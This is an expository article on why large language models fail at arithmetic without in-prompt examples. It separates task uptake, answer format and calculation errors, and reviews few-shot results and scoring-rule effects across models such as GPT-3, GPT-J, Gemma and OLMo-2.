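# Arithmetic in Large Language Models Without Examples, and What Examples in the Prompt Repair

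## Asking a language model to calculate: terms and ways to fail

A large language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces text that is likely to follow it. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, which includes sums in worksheets, price lists and exam papers. Models with only this training often get simple arithmetic wrong when the prompt contains only the question. Many of them do far better when the prompt first shows one or two solved sums, although the models themselves have not changed.

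The improvement has several possible explanations. Without the solved sums, the model may have continued the text with something other than an answer, answered in a form the scoring program could not read, or calculated wrongly. Each of these failures scores zero, and a solved example could plausibly help with any of them. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model writes a number.

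### How a model writes a number

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the token joins the text, and the step repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these single steps. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the probability of answering 124 is therefore

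P(124 | prompt) = P(1 | prompt) × P(2 | prompt, 1) × P(4 | prompt, 1, 2).

The model also has to stop at the right place, since a fourth digit would make it a different number.

The same model can earn different scores on the same question depending on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the right answer, 124, is a single token with probability 0.6, greedy decoding gives it every time and sampling gives it in about six attempts out of ten.

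Training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. This usually favours true statements of arithmetic, because most sums in print are correct. But Baptista and colleagues point out that no hard constraint stops a model from writing that 2 × 2 = 5; training can only make it improbable. A correct answer may also be only one of several good continuations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes this problem in a test where the model must supply the last word of a sentence. A standard language model cannot detect that the sentence should end there, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Similarly, "48 + 76 =" can be followed by the sum, a blank for a pupil to fill in, or a remark about the order of addition.

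Numbers have no natural division into tokens, and developers have split them in different ways. GPT-3's vocabulary came from repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text, which gave erratic results for digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example that 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Later designs are more regular. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

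Digits can be grouped in threes from the left or from the right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 start from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 that fit the same pattern. Arcee's Trinity Large starts from the right, as people do when they place commas, so the same number becomes 1, 234 and 567. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that each three-digit token then always stands for the same place value.

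For a small sum such as 48 plus 76, a model with three-digit tokens can write 124 in a single step. A model with single-digit tokens needs three steps and must write the leading 1 first, whereas a person adding on paper starts with the ones digit. The position of the token boundaries also affects which mistakes a model makes.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. The user supplies text, and the model continues it. It may well treat an instruction as the opening of a document and write more instructions instead of carrying it out, because instructions in documents are often followed by more instructions.

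An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further so that it treats the prompt as a request. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the first stage of this training still teaches the model to predict the next token, but uses instructions paired with good responses as the data. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the responses preferred by people, or by a program imitating their judgements, more likely. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) describes the outcome of instruction tuning as a stronger tendency to complete a question with an answer.

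The tuning data follows a fixed layout, called the chat template, in which special markers show where the user's text begins and where the model's reply should start. An instruction-tuned model used with its template therefore always has a signal that a reply is due, while a base model has one only if the prompt supplies it.

This makes the two kinds of model awkward to compare. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) notes that base models do not reliably follow instructions without examples, so it gives them three question-and-answer pairs before the question, while the tuned models get the question alone. The choice is sensible, but it means the two kinds of model receive different prompts.

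### Demonstrations, instructions and "no context"

A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question to be answered. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, a few-shot prompt contains several, and a k-shot prompt contains k. With chat models, researchers often present demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation. In-context learning is the change in a model's behaviour that demonstrations cause while its parameters stay fixed. Despite the word "learning", Brown and colleagues chose these terms to leave open whether the model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

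The sum 48 plus 76 is the same paper's example of two-digit addition. The table below shows it in three prompts, with invented but plausible continuations.

| Prompt | Right | Task not taken up | Answer not readable | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare expression: "48 + 76 =" | 124 | "76 + 48, since the order makes no difference" | "one hundred and twenty-four" | 114 |
| Instruction and question: "Add the numbers and give only the sum. What is 48 plus 76?" | 124 | "What is 53 plus 29? What is 67 plus 15?" | "It comes to one hundred and twenty-four." | 114 |
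| Two demonstrations: "31 + 25 = 56, 62 + 19 = 81, 48 + 76 =" | 124 | "... and so on down the page" | "124, 55 + 13 = 68", if the scorer takes the last number | 114 |

The wrong number is the same in each row because it comes from a natural mistake. 8 and 6 make 14, and forgetting to carry the 1 gives 114. The failures to take up the task differ, but each is plausible text. The first could appear in a lesson on addition and the second in a list of exercises. After two demonstrations, such continuations fit the prompt less well, because a sum has followed every equals sign so far. But the pattern has no obvious end, so a model that follows it may invent another problem after answering the one it was given.

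Real base models produce odder outputs than these. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes some that repeat the question and others that put fragments of web-page code between the tags where the answer should be.

The phrase "no task context" can mean that a prompt lacks demonstrations, an instruction, or both. Of the three prompts, the bare expression lacks both. The second is zero-shot but states the task, and the third leaves the model to infer the task from examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes instruction-based from example-based prompting. A prompt can combine the two. Brown and colleagues define zero-shot as an instruction in ordinary language without demonstrations, so a zero-shot score in their sense still involves some task context.

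The layout of a question can itself prompt a model to answer. Brown and colleagues list the format for two-digit addition as "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", with no separate instruction. The "A:" acts as a cue because in most documents where it follows a question, an answer comes next. They also use it on some multiple-choice tests as a generic cue that the completion should be an answer. A model that adds correctly in this format may fail on "48 + 76 =", and papers could report both results as zero-shot accuracy.

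Another kind of prompt asks for or demonstrates written working, also known as chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. For the running example, the working might read "8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry 1; 4 + 7 + 1 = 12; the answer is 124". The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can use the written 1 when it adds the tens.

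### Splitting accuracy into three factors

The usual scoring rule for arithmetic is exact match. A program extracts a number from the response and counts the answer as right only if that number equals the correct one. A near miss scores the same as a number that is far off or a response with no number at all. Programs differ in how they find the number, and some accept a much wider range of formats than others.

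For a response to score as right, the model must take up the task, the scorer must be able to read the answer, and the number must be correct. The rules of probability then give

accuracy = P(takes up the task) × P(readable answer, given that) × P(correct number, given both).

A model "takes up the task" if its continuation attempts the sum, well or badly. A response is "readable" if the scorer can extract the model's numerical answer from it. An unreadable response is an output-format failure, and the scorer marks it wrong even if the model could do the calculation.

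To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose a model is given 1,000 sums without demonstrations and attempts 500. The scorer can read 300 of those answers, and 270 of them are correct, so accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. With two demonstrations, the model attempts all 1,000 sums, the scorer can read 980 answers, and 882 are correct, so accuracy is 1 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The score more than triples, but the model is no better at adding, since 90% of the readable answers are correct in both cases.

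The same two scores also fit a different explanation. Suppose the model attempted every sum even without demonstrations, the scorer could read 98% of its answers, and only about 28% of those were correct. The product is again 0.27. If demonstrations then bring accuracy to 0.88, they have raised the last factor from 0.28 to 0.9, and the whole improvement comes from better calculation. Demonstrations may change one or more of the factors, but most studies report only the product, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

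Other researchers have also seen the need for this kind of separation. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, avoids zero-shot prompts for base models because a low score would not distinguish missing knowledge from failure to understand the requested format. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the benefit of demonstrations in classification tasks into using only the permitted labels, writing them in the expected form, and choosing the right one. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of calendar and clock problems, reports exact match and format compliance separately, and counts output that only repeats the prompt as a failure of generation rather than of calendar reasoning.

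Measured accuracy can come out slightly above the product in the identity, because a lenient scorer will count a continuation that ignores the task but contains the right number by luck. Separating the first two factors also takes some judgement. An empty pair of answer tags, for example, passes a format check but contains no answer, and it is hard to say whether the model attempted the sum.

A more serious problem is that the last factor is measured only on sums that passed the first two. In another invented example, half the sums are easy and the model always gets them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 80% of them right. Every answer is readable. If the model attempts only the easy sums without demonstrations, its last factor is 1. If it attempts all of them with demonstrations, the factor drops to 0.9. The demonstrations would seem to have damaged the model's arithmetic,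 although they only led it to attempt harder sums as well. A fair comparison of calculation must use the same sums with and without demonstrations.

The identity shows which factor is low, but not why. One possible explanation is coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the problems in the test. Number coverage concerns the particular numbers, such as how often 48 and 76 occur in the training text. Task coverage concerns the kind of problem, such as how much of that text consists of additions followed by their answers.

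## Accuracy with no, one and several demonstrations

Overall accuracy does not separate the three factors, but how it changes as demonstrations are added to the prompt gives some evidence about them. One solved sum can show a model what kind of answer is expected, but it can hardly teach the model to add. If the first one or two demonstrations bring nearly all the improvement, the model probably lacked a cue about the kind of answer expected. If accuracy keeps rising with many more demonstrations, or levels off far below 100%, a missing cue is not the whole explanation.

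### GPT-3's ten arithmetic tests

In the best-known measurements, from 2020, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, ten arithmetic tests. Each test had 2,000 random questions in the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:". An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The few-shot prompts contained 50 demonstrations.

The numbers in the "two-digit" tests came from the whole range 0 to 99, so about 19% of those questions include at least one single-digit number. Answers to the subtractions could be negative. The composite test combined three one-digit numbers, as in 6+(4*8).

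| Test | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Share of the few-shot gain reached with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 69% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 68% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 66% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 47% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 34% |
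| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 33% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 33% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 81% |
| One-digit composite | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 39% |

The last column divides the improvement from zero to one demonstration by the improvement from zero to 50. For five-digit addition and the composite test, the calculation uses the more precise zero-shot scores of 0.65% and 9.75% reprinted in *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022).

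One solved sum in the prompt produced almost all of the improvement in two-digit addition. For five-digit addition, the other 49 demonstrations added about twice as many percentage points as the first, so identifying the task as addition does not seem to have been enough.

The comparison has a weakness because a model that already scores 99.6% can barely improve. The first demonstration multiplied five-digit accuracy by more than five, while the next 49 together multiplied it by less than three. Measured by ratios, then, the first demonstration helped most even for long numbers. Ratios are arguably the more natural measure because the identity multiplies its factors.

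Ratios can also help check whether the first two factors could account for the whole improvement. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 got 76.9% of the two-digit additions right, so apart from lucky matches, it must have attempted the sum and given a readable answer at least that often. With demonstrations, its accuracy on five-digit sums rose about fourteenfold. If the demonstrations did not improve its calculation, at most 7% of its zero-shot responses to those sums could have been readable attempts. The two-digit and five-digit questions were worded the same way, so such a large difference is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the demonstrations also improved the calculation.

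This argument is not conclusive, because longer numbers could produce more formatting failures. Large numbers are often written with commas, and a strict scorer might reject "81,564" if the reference answer is "81564". Demonstrations without commas would then raise accuracy on five-digit sums but not on two-digit ones. Only the responses would show how often this happened.

GPT-3's zero-shot errors in subtraction may have a similar cause, a habit of always taking the smaller number from the larger. About half of all differences between two random numbers are negative, so a model with this habit would score about 50%. GPT-3 scored 58.0% on two-digit subtraction and 48.3% on three-digit subtraction. Demonstrations with negative answers would correct the habit. This is a guess, since the scores are not broken down by whether the answer is positive or negative.

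For multiplication, by contrast, the gain from demonstrations was small. One demonstration brought 81% of it, and after 50 the model still got more than 70% of the products wrong. By then it had seen the expected answer format 50 times, so most of the remaining errors were probably calculation errors.

Scores were lower with fewer demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues took this to mean that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, matters for computing correctly.

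More demonstrations did not always help the smaller versions of GPT-3. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 15.4% on two-digit addition with no demonstrations, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with 50. On three-digit addition it scored 1.4%, 15.4% and 8.4%, and on two-digit multiplication 6.2%, 11.0% and 7.1%. A lack of information can hardly explain the drop between one and 50 demonstrations, since 50 solved problems show everything that one does. Perhaps the long list of other numbers interfered with the calculation, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

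Model size mattered at least as much as demonstrations. On two-digit addition, the full model scored 76.9% with no demonstrations, which was higher than the 13-billion-parameter version scored with one or with 50.

### GPT-J on sums, products and units of time

GPT-3's results leave a wide gap between one demonstration and 50. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) fills part of that gap with overall scores for GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter base model from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers chose this model because its training text is public, which let them study how accuracy varies with how often the numbers appear in that text.

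The addition and multiplication tests had 5,000 questions each, in nearly the same layout as the GPT-3 tests. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, so the sums were somewhat easier than GPT-3's two-digit ones. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the same set of questions, tested the model on the rest, and averaged the results over five draws. They did the same for seven conversions between units of time, such as "What is 24 hours in minutes?". The set for minutes to seconds had 79 questions, and the others had 100 each.

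| GPT-J-6B, accuracy (%) by number of demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.6 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| Multiplication | 5.4 | 35.9 | 39.2 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| Minutes to seconds | 1.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 | 49.9 | 58.4 |
| Hours to minutes | 1.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 | 36.3 | 42.8 |
| Days to hours | 1.0 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Weeks to days | 1.0 | 13.1 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
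| Months to weeks | 1.0 | 30.1 | 63.3 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
| Years to months | 1.0 | 21.8 | 31.9 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| Decades to years | 3.1 | 76.5 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Addition accuracy rose from 1.6% to 88.2% with two demonstrations and then stayed about level. The later differences of up to three points may mean little, because the accuracies are averages over only five draws.

GPT-J must have been able to add already, because two solved sums cannot teach a model to answer thousands of others. Something kept that ability from showing when the prompt held only the question. GPT-J's zero-shot scores were also higher for multiplication than for addition, which would be very odd if they measured its ability to calculate. With two demonstrations, its addition score was more than 50 points higher than its multiplication score.

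The most likely explanation is that GPT-J seldom gave a readable answer to a question without examples. This is an inference, because Razeghi and colleagues do not classify the zero-shot outputs. It also does not show which of the first two factors was low. The "A:" at the end of the prompt was evidently a weaker cue for GPT-J than for GPT-3, which scored 76.9% on a similar test.

The explanation is not quite complete even here. If GPT-J calculated equally well with no demonstrations and with two, and every response with two demonstrations was a readable attempt, then about 2% of its zero-shot responses to additions were readable attempts (1.6 divided by 88.2), against 15% for multiplications (5.4 divided by 35.9). The addition and multiplication prompts differ only in the word "plus" or "times". That one word may have changed the usual continuation this much, for example because questions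 and answers about times tables are common in the training text. The demonstrations may also have affected the calculation itself, and differently for the two operations.

Multiplication levelled off near 40%. As with GPT-3, the model kept getting most products wrong after it had seen plenty of examples.

By contrast, accuracy on six of the seven conversions kept improving up to 16 demonstrations. The exception, weeks to days, changed little after eight. With two demonstrations, six of the seven conversions were harder for the model than ordinary multiplication, but with 16, six were easier.

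One reason may be that further demonstrations carry more information in these tests. A conversion such as "3 minutes is 180 seconds" contains the multiplier, 60, that every other question in the test needs, whereas "31 + 25 = 56" does not help anyone work out 48 + 76. Each new example repeats the multiplier with a different number, and some examples will be close to the question. The conversion from months to weeks may have depended on demonstrations even more. A month is not a whole number of weeks, yet the expected answers were whole numbers, so the test must have used a convention that the question doesn't state.

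Converting decades to years was the easiest, with 100% accuracy, since it only requires adding a zero to the number. Converting minutes to seconds also uses a single fixed multiplier, but accuracy was only 58.4%, evidently because multiplying by 60 is harder.

### Newer models

The early levelling-off also appears in Google's Gemma-2-2b, a smaller and more recent base model. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested it on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with 1,000 problems for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Each prompt had two demonstrations with numbers of the same lengths as in the question. Using more than two demonstrations changed accuracy only marginally.

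Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, even though the demonstrations used numbers as long as those in the question. The model also did better when the longer number came first, although order doesn't affect a sum. These errors look like weaknesses in calculation, and extra demonstrations did little to reduce them.

This result is somewhat at odds with GPT-3's five-digit addition, where accuracy nearly tripled between one demonstration and 50. The starting point may explain part of the difference, since the second demonstration could have brought much of GPT-3's improvement. How the models split numbers into tokens may also matter. Gemma-2-2b uses one token per digit, while GPT-3 split long numbers irregularly and may have needed more examples to handle the various splits.

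The instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model also makes some mistakes after two demonstrations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave it three-digit additions in prompts with two solved sums. They selected 800 questions, about half of which the model had answered wrongly, and trained small classifiers to predict the first digit of the correct sum from the model's internal activations. The better classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers infer that the model's activations often contain partial information about the correct answer that does not reach its output.

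Demonstrations can lower a tuned model's accuracy. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter chat model trained only on elementary-school material. Without demonstrations, it solved 34.0% of mathematics problems at that level and 6.0% of those beyond it. The demonstrations were solved word problems, with the same questions each time but the working written in different styles. Solutions in ordinary prose raised accuracy above the zero-shot score, while every other format, including terse equation-only solutions, lowered it. None of the demonstrations enabled the model to solve the more advanced problems.

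### Reading, comparing and finding numbers

Demonstrations can make an even larger difference to number tasks other than arithmetic. *ArabicNumBench* (2026) tests whether models can read Arabic numbers. Across 71 models, average accuracy was 28.76% with no demonstrations and 74.45% with several.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.57% with no examples and 99.05% with a few, so it can clearly read the numbers. Its zero-shot score was also close to those of far weaker models, with a median of 26.19% across all 71 models. If ability had determined the scores, a strong model should have stood out. It is more likely that most models gave answers that did not match the expected format.

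When the demonstrations included written working, the score of Gemini, one of the strongest models, fell back almost 70 points to 30.48%. Across all models, however, average accuracy was slightly higher with working, at 80.06%, than without it. Gemini's drop therefore seems unlikely to reflect a loss of the ability to read numbers.

Other benchmarks test a wider range of skills but do not compare different numbers of demonstrations. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which covers six abilities, including retrieving a number from a list, comparing numbers and recognising numbers inside a string of characters. The retrieval and comparison questions have eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. In the string test, the model must count the separate numbers in a jumble of letters and digits, such as the three in "effV2x98o7Lo".

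| Accuracy (%) | Find a number in a list | Compare numbers in a list | Count numbers, 50 characters | Count numbers, 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 30.6 | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 44.6 | 25.1 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | n/a | n/a |

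Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to models treating numbers as pieces of text rather than as quantities. But the tests also measure how well a model handles long inputs, so a model could fail them and still compare 9.9 and 9.11 correctly. A typical comparison question asks which position between 20 and 80 in a list holds the smallest number. To answer it, a model has to compare numbers and also keep track of positions in a text of about 3,700 tokens. The questions about stock prices and weather come with more than 27,000 tokens of data.

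Some scores are lower than weak numeracy can easily explain. On 1,000 retrieval questions about weather data, GLM-4-Long scored 8.4%, which is so low that random guessing would very rarely produce it. Either the wrong options were unusually misleading, or some of the model's responses contained no option the scorer could read.

In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on parts of NumericBench and on two other benchmarks. One of these, Number Cookbook, has 44 combinations of elementary tasks and number formats, such as comparing decimals or adding fractions. Exact-match accuracy was much lower on longer numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on shorter numbers and 40.2% on longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and 50.0%.

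For the longer numbers, Ni also gave credit for each correct digit, which raised GPT-5.4's score to 65.2%. Many of its wrong answers must therefore have been readable numbers with many correct digits. These are calculation errors, which a clearer cue about the form of the answer would not fix. Gemini 3's score on longer numbers rose from 63.4% with minimal reasoning to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used about 6,000 additional tokens per question.

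Ni's results are harder to interpret on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the numbers in school word problems. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26.4%, although it had scored 92.5% on the shorter numbers in Number Cookbook. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7% of the ordinary problems but 85.5% of those with an extra clause, which should have been harder. Ni concludes that skill with isolated numbers carries over only partly to numbers in prose. That may be right, but it does not explain why an extra clause would help. A scorer that failed to find the answer more often in responses to one set of problems than to another could produce a similar pattern.

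## Answers in the wrong form and what demonstrations do about them

A low score can come from missing answers or wrong ones, and researchers have to examine the responses to tell which. Several recent studies did so by sorting the failures or by scoring the same responses under more than one rule. Most used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems whose answers are single numbers. Word problems require more than a bare sum does, but responses to both can take the wrong form in the same ways.

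### Kinds of format failure

A model may continue or repeat the question instead of answering it. It may produce the requested format, such as a pair of answer tags, with nothing useful inside. It may give an answer that the scorer cannot find because the number is in the wrong place or has an unexpected symbol next to it. It may also fail to stop, so that extra text obscures the answer or the response reaches its length limit before giving one.

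The errors grouped together as format failures affect different factors of accuracy. When the model gives a number but the scorer misses it, only readability has failed. When the model continues the question instead of answering it, it has not attempted the task. The same is usually true when it puts a copy of the question between answer tags, even though that response looks more like an answer.

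A response may end before the answer because the evaluator set the length limit too low. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied only the maximum response length for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. With a limit of eight tokens, the model answered one question correctly (0.08%). With 256 tokens, accuracy was 51.55%, and 59.2% of the responses hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%.

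*GEMS* (2026) sorts apparent errors on GSM8K into answers that the extraction program missed, responses that looped until they reached 8,000 tokens, and miscalculations. It counts the loops as the model's own errors. That seems fair for responses that long, since 97% of the responses in Verma's test finished within 512 tokens.

### One set of responses, several scores

GSM8K scorers commonly use one of two rules. The strict rule accepts only a number that directly follows a marker, such as four hash marks. The lenient rule takes the last number in the response. The table applies both rules to invented answers to the question "What is 48 plus 76?".

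| Response | Strict rule finds | Lenient rule finds |
|---|---|---|
| "#### 124" | 124 | 124 |
| "The sum is 124." | nothing | 124 |
| "#### 124. I am 95% sure." | 124 | 95 |
| "124. What is 55 plus 13?" | nothing | 13 |
| "8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry", then the length limit | nothing | 4 |
| "What is 48 plus 76? What is 53 plus 29?" | nothing | 29 |

The first four responses all contain the right answer, but each rule misses two of them. The lenient rule also returns a number for the last two responses, which contain no answer. It finds a number in almost any text about arithmetic, so its low rate of unreadable responses can be misleading.

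The choice of rule can change a score greatly. In *zip2zip++* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% on GSM8K under a strict rule and 75% under a lenient one. In Verma's test of Qwen3-8B, the last-number rule gave 90.37% and the strict rule 87.87%. A third rule, which searched for set phrases or an equals sign, was looser than the strict rule but gave only 54.59% on the same text, perhaps because it often picked up an intermediate result.

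Scoring rules can even reverse a comparison between two models. *vSkipper* (2026) compares an original model with a modified version that skips some of its layers, using the two GSM8K scoring rules from a standard evaluation program. The modified model scored 5.5 points lower than the original under the lenient rule and 5.3 points higher under the strict one. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the lenient rule took 95 as the answer. The original often left out the marker that the strict rule expects before the answer, or wrote a dollar sign after it, so the strict rule rejected about a fifth of its responses.

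One remedy is to use the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise. When *zip2zip++* switched from the plain last-number rule to this combination, one 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49% to 70%, but the other scores hardly changed. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four patterns in order, ending with the last number, and fails to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K responses. When the answer is a single number, careful scoring can remove most of the purely technical misses.

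Even the strongest models still have trouble with more complicated answer formats. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested frontier models on problems from a linguistics olympiad, where the scorer compares a list of answers with the key line by line, so one missing line can make every later answer count as wrong. Light clean-up of the responses raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, but could not fix empty answers.

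### OLMo-2 1B: the right form without an attempt

Lenient scoring cannot help when the response contains no answer. Hou measured such a case in October 2026 with OLMo-2 1B, a base model with one billion parameters. Hou gave the model the GSM8K test questions under three prompts. The first was the question with only a request to put the final answer in a box. The second was a zero-shot template describing a conversation with an assistant that reasons first, then answers between tags. The third used the same template but placed three solved word problems, with their working, before the question.

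| Prompt | Correct (%) | Well-formed (%) | Correct among well-formed (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.23 | 17.4 | about 1 | 273 |
| Zero-shot template | 0.08 | 62.6 | about 0.1 | 97 |
| Template with three demonstrations | 18.27 | 94.2 | about 19 | 108 |

The fourth column is the second divided by the third. The model answered three questions correctly with the bare question, one with the template and 241 with the demonstrations.

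The template alone more than tripled the share of well-formed responses, but it did not produce more correct answers. The model could copy the tags from the template's description, but between them it often continued some other kind of text, for example by repeating the question.

The outer form of the responses explains little of the improvement from demonstrations. If the well-formed responses under the zero-shot template had been correct as often as those with demonstrations, about 19% of the time, the model would have scored about 12% instead of 0.08%. Demonstrations raised the share of well-formed responses by a factor of 1.5 and the accuracy among them by a factor of more than 100, though the zero-shot accuracy is very imprecise because it rests on a single correct answer.

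That second increase combines two factors from the identity, since a well-formed response may or may not attempt the problem. The repeated questions suggest that much of the increase came from the model attempting the problem more often. But the demonstrations also contained written working, which may have helped the model calculate, and the two effects can't be separated using the table. Hou concludes that the model, when given only the question, never started answering rather than getting the arithmetic wrong, and that this is why those responses were the longest.

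All these scores come from sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In a response of about 100 tokens, one unlucky token can spoil the answer. With three demonstrations, the same model solved 42.3% of a separate set of 1,024 problems using greedy decoding, compared with 21.4% when it sampled. The 18.27% score therefore understates what the model could do with demonstrations. Given only the question, however, the model scored 0.0% even with greedy decoding, before any further training.

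### Prompt templates and base models

Other base models respond to templates quite differently. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six of them 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as either an attempt to answer the question or a continuation of the text, regardless of whether the answer was right. This comes close to directly measuring the first factor in the identity.

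The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Hou's zero-shot template has the same wording. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all the models. The Qwen2.5 models did the opposite, answering every question when the prompt contained only the question.

Liu and colleagues then compared prompts for two mathematical Qwen2.5 base models, using greedy decoding. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

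| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The paper reports that dropping the template improved the score by about 60%. This is a relative gain over prompting with four demonstrations, from 23.8 to 38.2, a difference of 14.4 points. Compared with using Qwen's own template, the 7B model improved by about 44%.

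Qwen's developers included question-and-answer data from chat models in the original training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the questions and answers were joined as plain text, so the models learned to follow a bare question with an answer. If so, these "base" models had already received something like instruction tuning. Their results are weak evidence about a base model trained on ordinary documents, such as OLMo-2 1B, for which the bare question was almost useless as a prompt.

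A score from a single prompt format can understate a model's ability. The 7B model solved 69.0% of MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, when the prompt contained only the question, but 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template.

The table also shows that a model can do worse with demonstrations than with no context, possibly because a model that already answers in its own way shifts towards the style of the examples, which may suit it less. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes a case where demonstrations changed the content of an answer as well as its form. Asked how old the poet Lermontov was, an experimental model replied "26 years (1814–1841)". After a demonstration that gave Pushkin's year of birth, it replied "1814" to the same question. After demonstrations without dates, it replied "26 years". More varied wording in the training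 data later removed the effect in the examples that Yandex tested.

A scorer that takes the last number as the answer would have extracted 1841 from the first reply. In this case, demonstrations without dates fixed that reply, but the demonstration with a date led the model to answer a different question.

The same report finds that base models still often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot between samples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero on difficult mathematics and programming problems without demonstrations, but reached 80.7% on MATH-500 with five. Because MATH-500 is a much easier test, the contrast only suggests that demonstrations made the difference, though it is consistent with the older DeepSeek base model's low answering rate.

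### Better answers without the requested steps

Demonstrations do not necessarily improve every aspect of a response's form. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) wanted to study models that write their reasoning in at least three steps, so they tested whether Google's Gemma-2-9B base model would do this. They used 50 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

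| Gemma-2-9B base | Accuracy, no demonstrations (%) | Accuracy, three demonstrations (%) | Three or more steps, no demonstrations (%) | Three or more steps, three demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU | 16 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| BBH | 8 | 36 | 0 | 22 |

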